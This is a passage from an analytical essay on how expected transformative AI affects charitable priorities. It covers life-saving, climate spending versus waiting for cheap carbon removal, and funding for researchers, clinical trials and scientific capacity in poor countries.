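So far every year has counted equally, but few people seem to value their own lives that way. As Bostrom notes, hardly anyone would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The table compares 1,400 years of life with the ordinary 65 under several rules for valuing years.

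| Rule | Value of 1,400 years relative to 65 |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 21.5 times |
| Later years count less, at a rate Bostrom takes from health economics (value rises with years^0.74) | 9.7 times |
| Each doubling of total lifespan counts equally | 2.0 times |
| Years lose 1.5% of their value for each year of delay | 1.5 times |
| Years lose 3% of their value for each year of delay | 1.1 times |
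| Years after 70 count for nothing | 1.0 times |

The 3% rule nearly eliminates the advantage of a long life. But if AI also makes life twice as good from year ten on, the ratio under that rule rises from 1.1 to 2.0.

The choice of rule also determines how much weight a donor must give to tiny chances of enormous gains. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the child will live for a million years as a computer copy of a human mind. If every year counts equally, this adds 1,000 expected years, more than everything in the generous case combined. If each doubling counts equally, it adds less than 1% to the value of saving the child. It would be strange to choose between nets and deworming based on the first calculation, which is a good reason to prefer one of the lower rows.

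Bostrom calls the last rule the "full cup" view and rejects it. In his account, people think seventy years are enough because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the imagined medicine would prevent. He distinguishes the full cup view from the "fair innings" view, that everyone deserves a normal lifespan, because that span would be longer if people normally lived to 500. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that people can't know whether they would be better off without ageing. Someone who agrees can ignore the extra centuries and still have the ordinary reason to save a three-year-old, which is some 65 years of life.

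### Children near the technology and children elsewhere

Counting the years that future medicine may add makes saving a life more valuable where people are more likely to get that medicine. With the generous inputs, if an American child has an 80% chance of access and a Malawian child has a 20% chance, saving the American child adds 1,026 expected years and saving the Malawian child adds 303. Many people would find it unfair to rank children this way, since the Malawian child already has worse prospects. The ranking would seldom change where a donor gives, because saving a child's life in a rich country usually costs far more than 3.4 times as much as in a poor one.

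Someone who cares only about the total number of people, or total happiness, has less reason to be moved by this argument. Parents who lose a child sometimes have another. A very rich world after AI might also choose its population size, so one more survivor from 2026 could leave the later population unchanged. In his paper, Bostrom assumes instead that only the interests of people who already exist matter, and on that view a new person doesn't make up for the child who died. Similarly, most people wouldn't excuse killing an infant on the grounds that the parents can have another.

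### Older adults and end-of-life care

The possibility of longer lives can narrow the gap between the benefit of saving a child and that of saving an older person. Ordinarily, saving a 60-year-old with 20 years left would gain less than a third as many years as saving the child. Under the generous assumptions, a 60-year-old with an 85% chance of living another ten years can expect 577 years, compared with the child's 665. This result assumes medicine that makes old people young again. If medicine only slows ageing in people who are still young, the child's advantage grows.

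For someone close to death, the result depends heavily on timing. Suppose a hospital can keep a patient alive for one more year, with a 1% chance that a treatment worth 1,400 years arrives in that time. The year of care is worth 15 expected years. If the treatment would add only 20 years, the care is worth 1.2 expected years. But Zhavoronkov needs a decade to prove one drug, so the chance for a patient dying in 2026 is surely far below 1%. Amodei also warns that existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse. Preventing a heart attack at 60 gives a person a much better chance of living to receive a new treatment than prolonging the last months of a terminal illness does.

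Hospice care relieves pain within days, so the prospect of transformative AI is no reason to cut it. But a remote hope of rejuvenation could lead doctors and families to keep patients alive through treatment the patients don't want. Patients' own wishes are a better guide than that hope, though others often misjudge them. In a 1998 study cited by Bostrom, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people deciding on their behalf thought the patients would give up more.

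## Cutting emissions now when AI may bring better technology

The benefits of climate spending arrive even more slowly than those of deworming. Preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions in 2026 avoids a little damage every year for centuries, and most of those years come after almost any forecast date for transformative AI. Several technology industry leaders also expect AI to deal with climate change.

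In September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that "astounding triumphs" such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace, according to Fortune (2024). A month later an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could power AI and still meet its climate goals. Schmidt replied that the world would miss those goals anyway and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", ITPro reports.

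Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In September 2026 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that "if you want a future that's sustainable, lean into AI". He also said that the world would certainly be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years. Noah Gordon notes in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) that Huang didn't know which technology would replace fossil fuel, and mentioned solar, nuclear, fusion and hydro.

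The remarks of all three suggest a further argument that a donor might find persuasive: if AI will bring much better technology in ten years, paying for expensive emissions cuts today is a waste of money. None of them said that people should stop cutting emissions, and Schmidt was arguing against restrictions on AI. In MIT Technology Review, the journalist James Temple (2024) replied to Altman that fixing the climate is a promise "no one is in a position to make". That's fair, but a high enough probability would be sufficient for a donor.

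### What ten years of delay would do

Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, with a best estimate of about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so another ten years at that rate would add about 0.18°C.

If all emissions stopped, temperatures would roughly level off and then remain high for centuries. Oceans and plants absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit fairly quickly, but between 15% and 40% is still in the air a thousand years later.

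If AI makes fusion power cheap in 2036, that will cut emissions from then on, but it won't undo the warming from a tonne emitted in 2026. A donor who skips a cut now and wants to make up for it later has to remove the carbon dioxide from the air. Much of what people hope AI will invent, including better solar panels and batteries, therefore can't substitute for cutting emissions today.

Future clean energy would slightly reduce the damage from a tonne emitted today, because an extra tonne does less harm in a cooler world. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. Without AI, a tonne emitted in 2050 does $166 of damage if climate policy stays weak and $132 if governments set the best possible carbon tax. Strong cuts elsewhere therefore lower the value of cutting that tonne by about a fifth.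 Eliminating emissions entirely would probably lower it further, since 23% of emissions remain in 2100 even with that tax.

Carbon removal can't repair everything either. Sterman says in MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) that "Greenland and Antarctica aren't going to magically re-freeze". In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) describe AI's present emissions as a "carbon debt". Even if AI's inventions eventually offset those emissions, damage from the warming in between will last for decades to millennia.

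But this persistence means AI could also reduce the value of a climate project. A tonne of carbon dioxide does damage for centuries, so most of the benefit of avoiding it comes late, when AI may have made removal cheap.

### When is it cheaper to wait?

Suppose cheap removal might become available in T years. The cost of emitting a tonne now and waiting is

M + p × R ÷ (1 + r)^T + (1 − p) × D

- M is the damage the tonne does in the first T years.
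- p is the chance that cheap removal arrives and that somebody pays to remove the tonne.
- R is the price of removing it, and r is the discount rate.
- D is the damage it does after year T if nobody removes it.

M and D are present values. Cutting the tonne now is worthwhile if the cut costs less than this total.

M and D together make up the *social cost of carbon*, the damage one extra tonne does over its lifetime. DICE gives $84 for a tonne emitted in 2025, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate in 2023 was $190. The table uses both, with a discount rate of 4% and damage that grows with the economy at 2% a year. On those assumptions, 18% of the damage comes in the first ten years. The chances and removal prices in the table are guesses.

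| What AI does for removal | Years | Chance | Removal price | Cost of waiting, $84 damage | Cost of waiting, $190 damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% | – | $84 | $190 |
| Pessimistic | 20 | 20% | $100 | $82 | $173 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 80% | $50 | $56 | $92 |
| Optimistic, but half as likely that anyone pays | 10 | 40% | $50 | $70 | $141 |
| Very optimistic | 5 | 95% | $10 | $19 | $34 |

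In the optimistic case with $84 of damage a tonne, cuts that cost less than $56 a tonne are still worth making now. The prospect of AI changes the decision only for cuts that cost between $56 and $84. Real cuts range from home insulation that pays for itself to measures that cost hundreds of dollars a tonne, and the most expensive are not worth making with or without AI. Even if removal were certain to be available in ten years and cost nothing, a tonne emitted now would still do $15 of damage before it was removed.

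The very optimistic case does change the answer for many projects, but it requires a huge fall in the price of capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Machines that do this currently cost several hundred dollars a tonne or more to run. Separating a tonne of carbon dioxide from ordinary air also takes at least about 120 kilowatt-hours of energy, a physical limit that applies to any machine. Removing ten years of emissions at that limit would use about as much energy as the world's electricity supply provides in a year and a half. Today's machines need more than ten times the minimum. Planting trees or spreading crushed rock avoids this limit but needs a lot of land.

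Someone would also have to pay for the removal. At $50 a tonne, removing ten years of emissions would cost $20 trillion, or about a sixth of a year's world output. If AI had made the economy grow by 20% a year for ten years, the same removal would cost under 3% of a year's output. People could easily afford this, but Gordon points out that nobody makes money from cleaning the air. Some climate modelers nevertheless assume that removal will grow a thousandfold in two or three decades.

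The same rule also covers extinction. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before year ten, the cost of waiting in the optimistic case falls by another $4, because nobody would be left to suffer the later damage or pay for removal.

AI could also change how much damage each tonne of emissions does. When Ye and colleagues add AI with a modest effect on growth, comparable to earlier computing, the damage from a tonne emitted in 2025 falls from $84 to $61, mainly because better forecasts and warnings help people adapt. If AI does as much for growth as an industrial revolution, the damage from a tonne emitted in 2050 rises from $166 to $425. Losing a dollar matters less to richer descendants, but in DICE, warming destroys a share of output, so a bigger economy loses more dollars. The $425 estimate also depends on this much richer world keeping today's weak climate policy, which seems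 doubtful if clean energy costs it very little by then.

### The older argument about waiting

Economists argued about waiting for better technology long before anyone expected AI to supply it. In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued that letting emissions rise for some years and then cutting them faster would lead to the same concentration of carbon dioxide at a lower cost. Old power stations could wear out instead of closing early, money not spent on cuts would grow in other investments, and better technology would become available. They didn't recommend doing nothing, because somebody had to develop that technology. Nordhaus later simply assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels at some price.

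The main reply, from Michael Grubb and others, was that technology doesn't get cheaper just because time passes. Much of the fall in price comes from *learning by doing*, as companies find out how to make a product cheaply by making a lot of it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled, and by around 90% during the 2010s. Panels would have stayed expensive if every buyer in 2000 had waited for the price to fall.

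Under the usual formula, the price falls by 20% each time the cumulative amount doubles. If carbon removal costs $600 a tonne today and its price falls as fast as solar's did, reaching about $100 would take eight doublings, which would bring cumulative removal to 256 times the total so far. If that total is a million tonnes (an invented figure), buyers would spend about $37 billion to reach that price.

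If AI researchers find a better chemical that halves the starting price to $300, only five doublings are needed, and the bill falls to about $4 billion. So someone who expects AI to redesign removal soon has a good reason not to buy much of it at $600. AI probably weakens the case for subsidizing expensive early technology more than the case for any other climate spending, because the buyer is paying mainly to lower later prices and only a little for the tonnes removed.

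How far this applies depends on whether AI can learn in simulation what manufacturers learn from production. A model might find a better material in a week, but a new plant still leaks, clogs and breaks down in ways nobody predicted. If everyone stops buying, p in the rule above falls, because there will be no factories ready to use the better material when it arrives.

### AI's effect on emissions so far

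AI currently adds to emissions. According to MIT Sloan, AI and data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and produced about 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions from energy. Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend $745 billion on data centres in 2026, up from $420 billion in 2025, and that data centres will use 3% to 5% of all electricity by 2030.

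Some of that electricity will come from new gas plants. *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has signed a deal with Chevron for a large one in Texas, and that Amazon is planning the largest fossil fuel power station in American history. Deals for clean power can be misleading. Sterman gives the example of a company that bought the output of an existing nuclear plant for its data centre. The plant generated no more than before, so other customers had to get their power from elsewhere on a grid that runs mostly on coal and gas.

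The climate analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), in *BRIEFING – State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, thinks AI may already emit more over its whole lifecycle than international aviation. If data centres keep growing unregulated, he expects that growth to add more emissions in 2035 alone than electric cars will have saved in the previous ten years. Sterman and Turliuk are less worried. They project that data centres will add only about 0.1°C of warming by 2100, because the rest of the economy emits so much more and both chips and power grids are getting cleaner.

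Estimates of the emissions AI could save are larger. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that AI could save 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or about 0.75 billion after subtracting AI's own emissions, according to Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts*. In *Green and intelligent*, Stern and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in power, food and transport, for instance by making wind farms more productive and meat substitutes more competitive. Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* cites this estimate. All of these savings depend on people adopting the applications.

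AI also helps companies find and extract oil and gas. A study published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026 estimates the effect on emissions. Its authors include Holly and Will Alpine, former Microsoft employees who campaign on the issue, and the Purdue University economist Maksym Chepeliev. The study ran 64 scenarios in a model of the world economy where AI can raise productivity in both fossil fuels and renewables. When productivity rose in both, emissions increased by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of energy emissions in 2024, according to Public Citizen. That is about 3 to 13 times what data centres emit now. Emissions fell only when AI did not raise fossil fuel productivity, Holly Alpine told Axios (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026).

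This is partly because cheaper extraction lowers the price of fuel, so people burn more of it. In a separate model from *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), a 1% rise in fossil productivity initially lowers the price of fossil energy by about 0.9%. The effect may be weaker in practice if oil producers hold back supply to keep prices up. The American Petroleum Institute objects that the industry is producing more energy while reducing emissions.

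Some higher figures look much less reliable. *Counting own goals* (2026) starts from an estimate that companies could extract 470 to 1,000 billion extra barrels from existing fields by 2050, and arrives at 7.8 to 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The top of that range corresponds to about 38 billion extra barrels a year, roughly as much as the world uses now. Most of those barrels would surely replace other oil instead of adding to it.

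Subtracting the Alpines' 1.8 billion tonnes from Stern and colleagues' 5.4 billion would not give AI's net benefit. The Alpines' figure already includes AI's help for renewables, while Stern and colleagues estimated how much particular applications could reduce emissions. The Alpine study also leaves out data centres and methane.

Economic growth could matter more than any of this. In Sterman and Turliuk's simulator, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI makes the world economy 25% larger. Ye and colleagues find that AI adds 0.1°C if its effect on growth is modest, and 0.8°C, for a total of 4.2°C, if it amounts to an industrial revolution. In the second case, AI would have to cut emissions per dollar of output by about 90% to cancel out the emissions it causes. Sweden, with an effective carbon tax, took 26 years to achieve a comparable fall.

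Two of these models leave out the kind of breakthrough Altman and Huang have in mind. Ye and colleagues assume that AI's applications cut emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, and the Alpine study leaves out fusion and long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus, who advised the Alpine team, told Axios, "I don't know how one would anticipate that and model it." Both sets of results are therefore good evidence about AI that speeds up the existing economy, but little evidence about AI that produces a century's worth of inventions in a decade. Sterman and Turliuk's framework allows for breakthroughs, but they regard these as speculative and expect any emissions savings to come late.

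### What AI could speed up and what it might not

Breakthroughs are most plausible in science and engineering. Demis Hassabis has wondered whether AI could design the "perfect battery", and the investor Reid Hoffman thinks it could help people build fusion power. Amodei's list includes carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat. Even without new inventions, AI can make power grids more efficient by predicting supply and demand.

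Another option is to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng believes AI could improve the science. Spraying would cool the planet within a year or two and cost far less than removing carbon dioxide. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere, so the oceans would stay acidic, and if the spraying ever stopped, the warming it had masked would return within a decade or so. A donor who relies on spraying therefore needs governments to agree about the temperature for a very long time.

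Even a very good invention may not replace existing power stations. Suppose a new gas plant produces electricity at 6 cents a unit, with 3 cents going to construction and 3 cents to fuel and staff. If a fusion plant sold electricity at 5 cents, companies would stop building gas plants, but owners of existing ones could keep running them profitably at any price above 3 cents because they have already paid for construction. The gas plants that companies are building for AI today could therefore run for another thirty years or more.

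Permits and politics could be slower still. A fusion plant needs a site, a licence and a grid connection, and neighbours may sue to stop it. Coal regions have political representation, and oil companies also have AI, so lobbying would improve on both sides. Renewables have also had trouble displacing fossil fuels when demand keeps growing. A study from the University of Sussex and Central European University concluded that much of the new renewable power is meeting extra demand, including from data centres and air conditioning (described in Welstead (2026), *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains*).

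Brian Janous, a data centre developer who used to work with Holly Alpine at Microsoft, does not expect politics to be decisive. He told Axios that clean technology is "going to win anyway" and that people should concentrate on using AI to advance it. He may be right about new power plants, since solar is often already the cheapest option.

### Research, deployment, policy and adaptation

AI undercuts some climate projects far more than others. The table assumes a ten-year median for transformative AI with a constant hazard, and shows how many of a project's tonnes still count if AI would eventually have prevented the same emissions anyway. The columns differ in how long AI takes to clean up the energy system after it arrives. (The figures count tonnes without discounting, and the years are invented.)

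| Project | Years in which it avoids emissions | Clean-up at once | 5 years later | 15 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a coal plant ten years early | 1–10 | 70% | 91% | 100% |
| Building a solar farm | 1–30 | 41% | 55% | 80% |
| Passing a carbon tax | 3–40 | 30% | 41% | 64% |
| Researching a new battery | 15–50 | 13% | 19% | 38% |

The right-hand column seems closer to the truth than the left because power stations last so long. If so, deployment is fairly safe and early closures are the safest. Battery research does worst because its benefits come late and people expect AI to be good at inventing batteries.

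Stopping methane leaks is another quick project, because methane breaks down after about twelve years. Much of the warming prevented by fixing a leak in 2026 would have happened before cheap removal is likely to exist.

The table probably undervalues policy. If AI makes the economy grow faster, a carbon tax applies to far more emissions than its supporters planned for. Ye and colleagues estimate that extra warming would cancel a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains under weak policy, but less than 4% under the best carbon tax. They also find that good climate policy would increase investment in AI, because there would be less damage to the economy that AI serves. A tax would also direct some AI research towards cleaner technology, but it wouldn't fully solve the oil problem. *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* reports that a carbon price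 in the Alpine study reduced the extra emissions without eliminating them.

Adaptation means adjusting to the warming that happens anyway, and its benefits can come soon or over decades. A flood warning can save lives next month, while a sea wall protects a city for fifty years and is worth more if AI makes the city rich. Ye and colleagues estimate that, at 3°C of warming, AI could at most reduce the damage from 3.1% of world output to 1.8%. Some of that reduction would come from AI replacing work that charities pay for now, such as local forecasting, but people who can't afford to move or rebuild will need help for as long as they stay poor.

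Some climate investors have started to take AI into account. Bill Gates, a large investor in clean technology, said in 2024 that AI would accelerate green solutions. Andrew Beebe argues in Heatmap News that AI's future climate benefits are worth the risks. He cites a 17-week trial in 2024 in which Google tested a system for avoiding contrails, the heat-trapping clouds that aircraft leave behind, on 2,400 American Airlines flights. Such a system can reduce warming within days of an airline adopting it, so Beebe could be right about its value regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

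The prospect of better technology is less of a concern for donors who fund advocacy than for investors in expensive hardware. Some climate charities claim to prevent a tonne of emissions for a few dollars by changing laws. Those claims are hard to verify, but if they are even roughly correct, cutting emissions this way costs less than the $19 a tonne that waiting would cost in the very optimistic case.

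## Training researchers and building scientific institutions

Battery research did worst of the climate projects because its benefits come late and AI may be good at inventing batteries. Much spending on science has the same two problems. A doctorate takes about five years, and a new laboratory or a network of hospitals that can run drug trials often takes longer. If AI can do research before the students graduate and the institutions open, a donor who pays for them now might get very little in return.

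How much AI reduces the value of training researchers and building scientific institutions depends on which parts of research it takes over. Scientists choose questions, develop theories, design and run experiments, collect data and check one another's results. Regulators may then have to approve what they invent, and people have to adopt it. By late 2026, AI was very good at some of these tasks and had had little effect on others.

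### Research tasks in late 2026

AI has made the most progress in mathematical theory. OpenAI's models settled a fairly well-known conjecture in May, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and produced 706 significant results in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

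Checking the proof was quick too. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, and by the next day independent mathematicians had run all 17 million lines through several checkers. Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Few other sciences have anything like Lean, though. A drug designed by AI still has to be tested in people before anyone knows whether it works.

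AI has also become good at choosing experiments, at least those run on computers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them, so the model's programming skill didn't affect its score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its lead could be small. It cost about a thirtieth as much as an average human attempt. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

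AI research is unusually easy to automate because most of it happens on computers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI does, and estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work entirely alone. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI did them, and had a separate Claude grade how automated each task was.

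The company's own models therefore produced the rating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports that rating with its estimate of doubled progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Models seem to be worse at choosing what to study than at designing studies, though they may just choose differently from people. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. The graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they rated the designs of almost all the 2026 models above his. They usually considered these models' questions less valuable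 than Snyder's. But the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were good, so it is hard to know what a better model would have to learn.

Judging safety research is also difficult for AI. On TASTE, a test from Anthropic, the best result came from Claude Fable 5, which picked the same proposal as experienced researchers in 60% of 92 pairs at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Guessing would get 50%, and human researchers would get an estimated 77%.

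In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but did far worse at matching its concrete approaches. This test would penalise even a brilliant idea if no human had thought of it, so the result is stronger evidence that AI chooses different approaches from researchers than that it chooses bad ones.

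Collecting data from the physical world has changed much less. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that AI helps with reading, analysis and writing, while most biomedical projects are held up by funding and recruitment. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months, if it comes at all, and recruiting people for a clinical study takes years.

### When automating one task makes another more valuable

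In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) suggests drawing a pie chart of what slows a research problem down, with slices such as insight, routine labour and experiments. If AI removes some slices, the others take up nearly all the remaining time. People who can do the remaining tasks then become more valuable, provided that nothing else can replace those tasks.

Suppose a finding about malaria mosquitoes takes one researcher six months of fieldwork and six months of analysis.

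| What AI does | Human work per finding | Findings per researcher per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 1 |
| All the analysis | 6 months | 2 |
| All the analysis and 80% of the fieldwork | 1.2 months | 10 |
| Everything | None | No researcher needed |

If AI does a share s of the work, each researcher can produce 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many findings. An extra researcher therefore becomes more valuable as AI does more of the work, until AI can do all of it and an extra researcher is worth almost nothing.

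This probably overstates the value of researchers. Someone who knows only analysis would need retraining to contribute anything in the second row. Each finding may also become less useful as the number of findings grows. If doubling the number halves the value of each, the gain disappears. AI could also make fieldwork unnecessary by simulating mosquitoes well enough that nobody has to catch them.

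Nobody knows how long researchers would remain highly valuable. Mechanize's *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* argues that AI medical researchers won't be enough, because new treatments depend on other industries, as MRI scanners depended on plants that make liquid helium. But Mechanize wants AI to build and run those industries too. If AI can do that, the shortage of human labour that makes researchers valuable could end in many fields at about the same time.

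### Doctorates and research grants

A doctoral student who starts in 2026 should graduate in 2031. If the median arrival time for AI that can do every research task is ten years, and its chance of arriving each year is constant as long as it hasn't already arrived, the student has a 71% chance of graduating first. If the graduate would otherwise have a 35-year career but contributes nothing once that AI arrives, the doctorate keeps 30% of the value it would have had without that AI, at a discount rate of 2.6%.

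If partial automation makes the graduate twice as productive in the meantime, the doctorate keeps 60%. To keep all of it, the graduate has to be about 3.3 times as productive, which in the mosquito example happens when AI does 70% of the work. So it is quite possible for AI to make a doctorate more valuable, even if it also ends the graduate's career early. (These figures leave out the research that students do during their training, which counts in the doctorate's favour.)

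Shortening the training from five years to two, with the career just as long, raises the 30% only to 37%. What the student learns probably matters more. A student who learns to run field studies or clinical trials seems a safer investment than one who learns only to analyse data, because AI can already do much of the analysis. Training people to choose good questions is risky, because AI is bad at this now but may improve.

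Grants for existing researchers produce results sooner than training new ones, but AI may soon be able to do the same research for less. Suppose a modelling study costs $300,000 now and AI could do it for $10,000 in three years. Paying for it now makes sense only if having the answer three years earlier is worth at least $290,000. It could easily be worth that much if the study will help a country choose which malaria medicine to buy next year, but this is less likely if nobody will use the study for a decade.

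Funders could also let researchers move money between tasks. If the efficiency that Sherburn measured keeps doubling every three months, it will double four to six times while researchers wait for a decision on an ordinary grant application. A budget that commits a laboratory to three years of hand-coded analysis may be out of date before the money arrives. If the laboratory were free to move that money, it could pay for more experiments instead.

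### Medical trials after AI finds the drug

Medicine is a good test of the bottleneck model because a drug must go through many steps after it is discovered. In the 2025 podcast *Will AI solve medicine?*, Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research at Coefficient Giving, follow a drug from discovery through animal tests and human trials to manufacturing and delivery. They ask where AI could speed this up and where biology, data or economics would still limit it. In a series of essays on what AI progress means for medical progress, Trefethen also argues that AI could help lead to an Alzheimer's cure but will not suddenly lead to one.

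Those two conclusions are compatible. Suppose a new drug takes fifteen years to reach patients: five years of laboratory work, eight of trials, one of review and one of distribution. If AI cuts the laboratory work to six months, patients still wait ten and a half years. A trial network that cut the trials from eight years to six would shorten the wait by two years, both for this drug and for every other drug that AI designed.

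Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* disputes Amodei's prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials could take a single year. However good the drug, trial staff still have to recruit perhaps 1,000 patients at ten sites, satisfy regulators and ship fragile vials to hospitals. For chronic diseases, they may also have to wait years to see whether patients become disabled or their organs fail. The final trials of recent Alzheimer's drugs, for example, followed patients for about eighteen months, and a prevention trial would take much longer.

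AI could make some trials smaller. If it helps researchers find a drug with twice the effect, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect that effect. Choosing patients better would also help. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines*, an AI model was three times as accurate as standard tests for this purpose. But a trial with 250 patients instead of 1,000 may still have to follow them for eighteen months.

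Approval usually takes less time than the trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs in about ten months, or six for urgent ones, and can move faster in emergencies. In 2020 a key FDA meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this was possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days in advance. A month matters a great deal in a pandemic, but cutting a month from a ten-year programme would hardly change when a cure arrives.

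Longer delays are common where patients are poor. The final-stage trial of RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, ran from 2009 to 2014. The World Health Organization recommended wide use only in 2021, after pilot programmes in three African countries.

Much of the data for medical AI also has to come from trials. Asimov Press argues that AI needs detailed results from people, especially from small early studies, before it can design much better drugs. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that there is no existing "Cancer Data Bank" that only needs organising, and that some of the data can be collected only as fast as people age. This is a strong reason to start slow studies before transformative AI arrives. If researchers begin following a group of adults in 2026, they will have ten years of data by 2036, a decade earlier than if an AI started the same study in 2036.

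The capacity to run clinical trials is probably one of the scientific investments that AI is least likely to make less valuable, unless simulation becomes good enough to replace most testing in people. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI raised that to three in ten, trials using the same hospitals and staff would yield three times as many approved drugs.

### Scientific capacity in poor countries

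Part of this capacity has to be in poor countries, because researchers need to know whether a malaria drug works for the people who catch malaria. Mousa points out that data on people whom medical research has neglected also takes a long time to build up.

Suppose AI designs a malaria drug in 2036 that could prevent a tenth of the roughly 600,000 deaths a year. If building somewhere to test it then takes five years, 300,000 people die whom the drug could have saved. This example overstates the benefit of building trial sites now, since African researchers already have some, including the eleven sites in seven countries where the RTS,S malaria vaccine was tested. But if AI produces ten promising drugs at once, the existing sites may not have the capacity to test them all right away.

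AI could also help scientists in poor countries directly. A laboratory in Malawi that sends its data to London or Boston for analysis could use AI to analyze the data itself, which would make its access to patients and samples more valuable. It would still need freezers, reagents and steady electricity. A donor who expects AI analysis to be cheap should therefore be more willing to pay for those, and less willing to pay for a foreign degree in statistics.

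Some of the data is already being lost. Kudymowa notes that American aid cuts in 2025 disrupted routine health records and the Demographic and Health Surveys, a major source of information about births, deaths and illness in poor countries. If nobody records what children weigh in 2026, an AI in 2036 can't go back and measure it. Even good local research may not help patients if the clinics have no nurses or medicine.

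### Should people stop working on slow questions?

*The costs of caution*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that if people would otherwise have cured cancer in 2200, AI that can do human research has a good chance of curing it within a few years of arriving. The essay supports slowing AI development even though this would delay such cures, but the same argument is also a case for holding off on research grants. A project that would have brought the cure forward from 2200 to 2190 makes no difference to when cancer is cured if AI finds a cure in 2045.

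This is a good reason to stop funding work that nobody needs soon and that AI could later do cheaply from scratch, but it doesn't justify ending data collection. It also depends on transformative AI arriving and on people being able to use its discoveries.

Using what AI discovers may require people who understand it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A mathematician who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it.

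That may not matter to someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but it matters more to mathematicians, who hoped a proof would reveal ideas they could use elsewhere. AI may learn to explain its work better, and mathematicians expect to spend the next few months looking for insights in this proof. *How AI could slow scientific progress* describes a wider problem in which the number of papers and researchers has grown enormously without a matching growth in breakthroughs. AI could make this worse if universities keep rewarding quantity and scientists have no more time to read than before.

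Governments also need people who can judge what AI discovers. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that faster technology effectively slows down everything that doesn't accelerate with it, including human deliberation. An official with a week to decide whether a new AI-designed virus is safe to build would want advice from a virologist who doesn't work for the company selling it. AI advisers might help, but the official would need a way to check their advice. A few well-trained scientists could be very valuable for this, though that wouldn't justify training as many as universities do now.

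### German science after the dismissals

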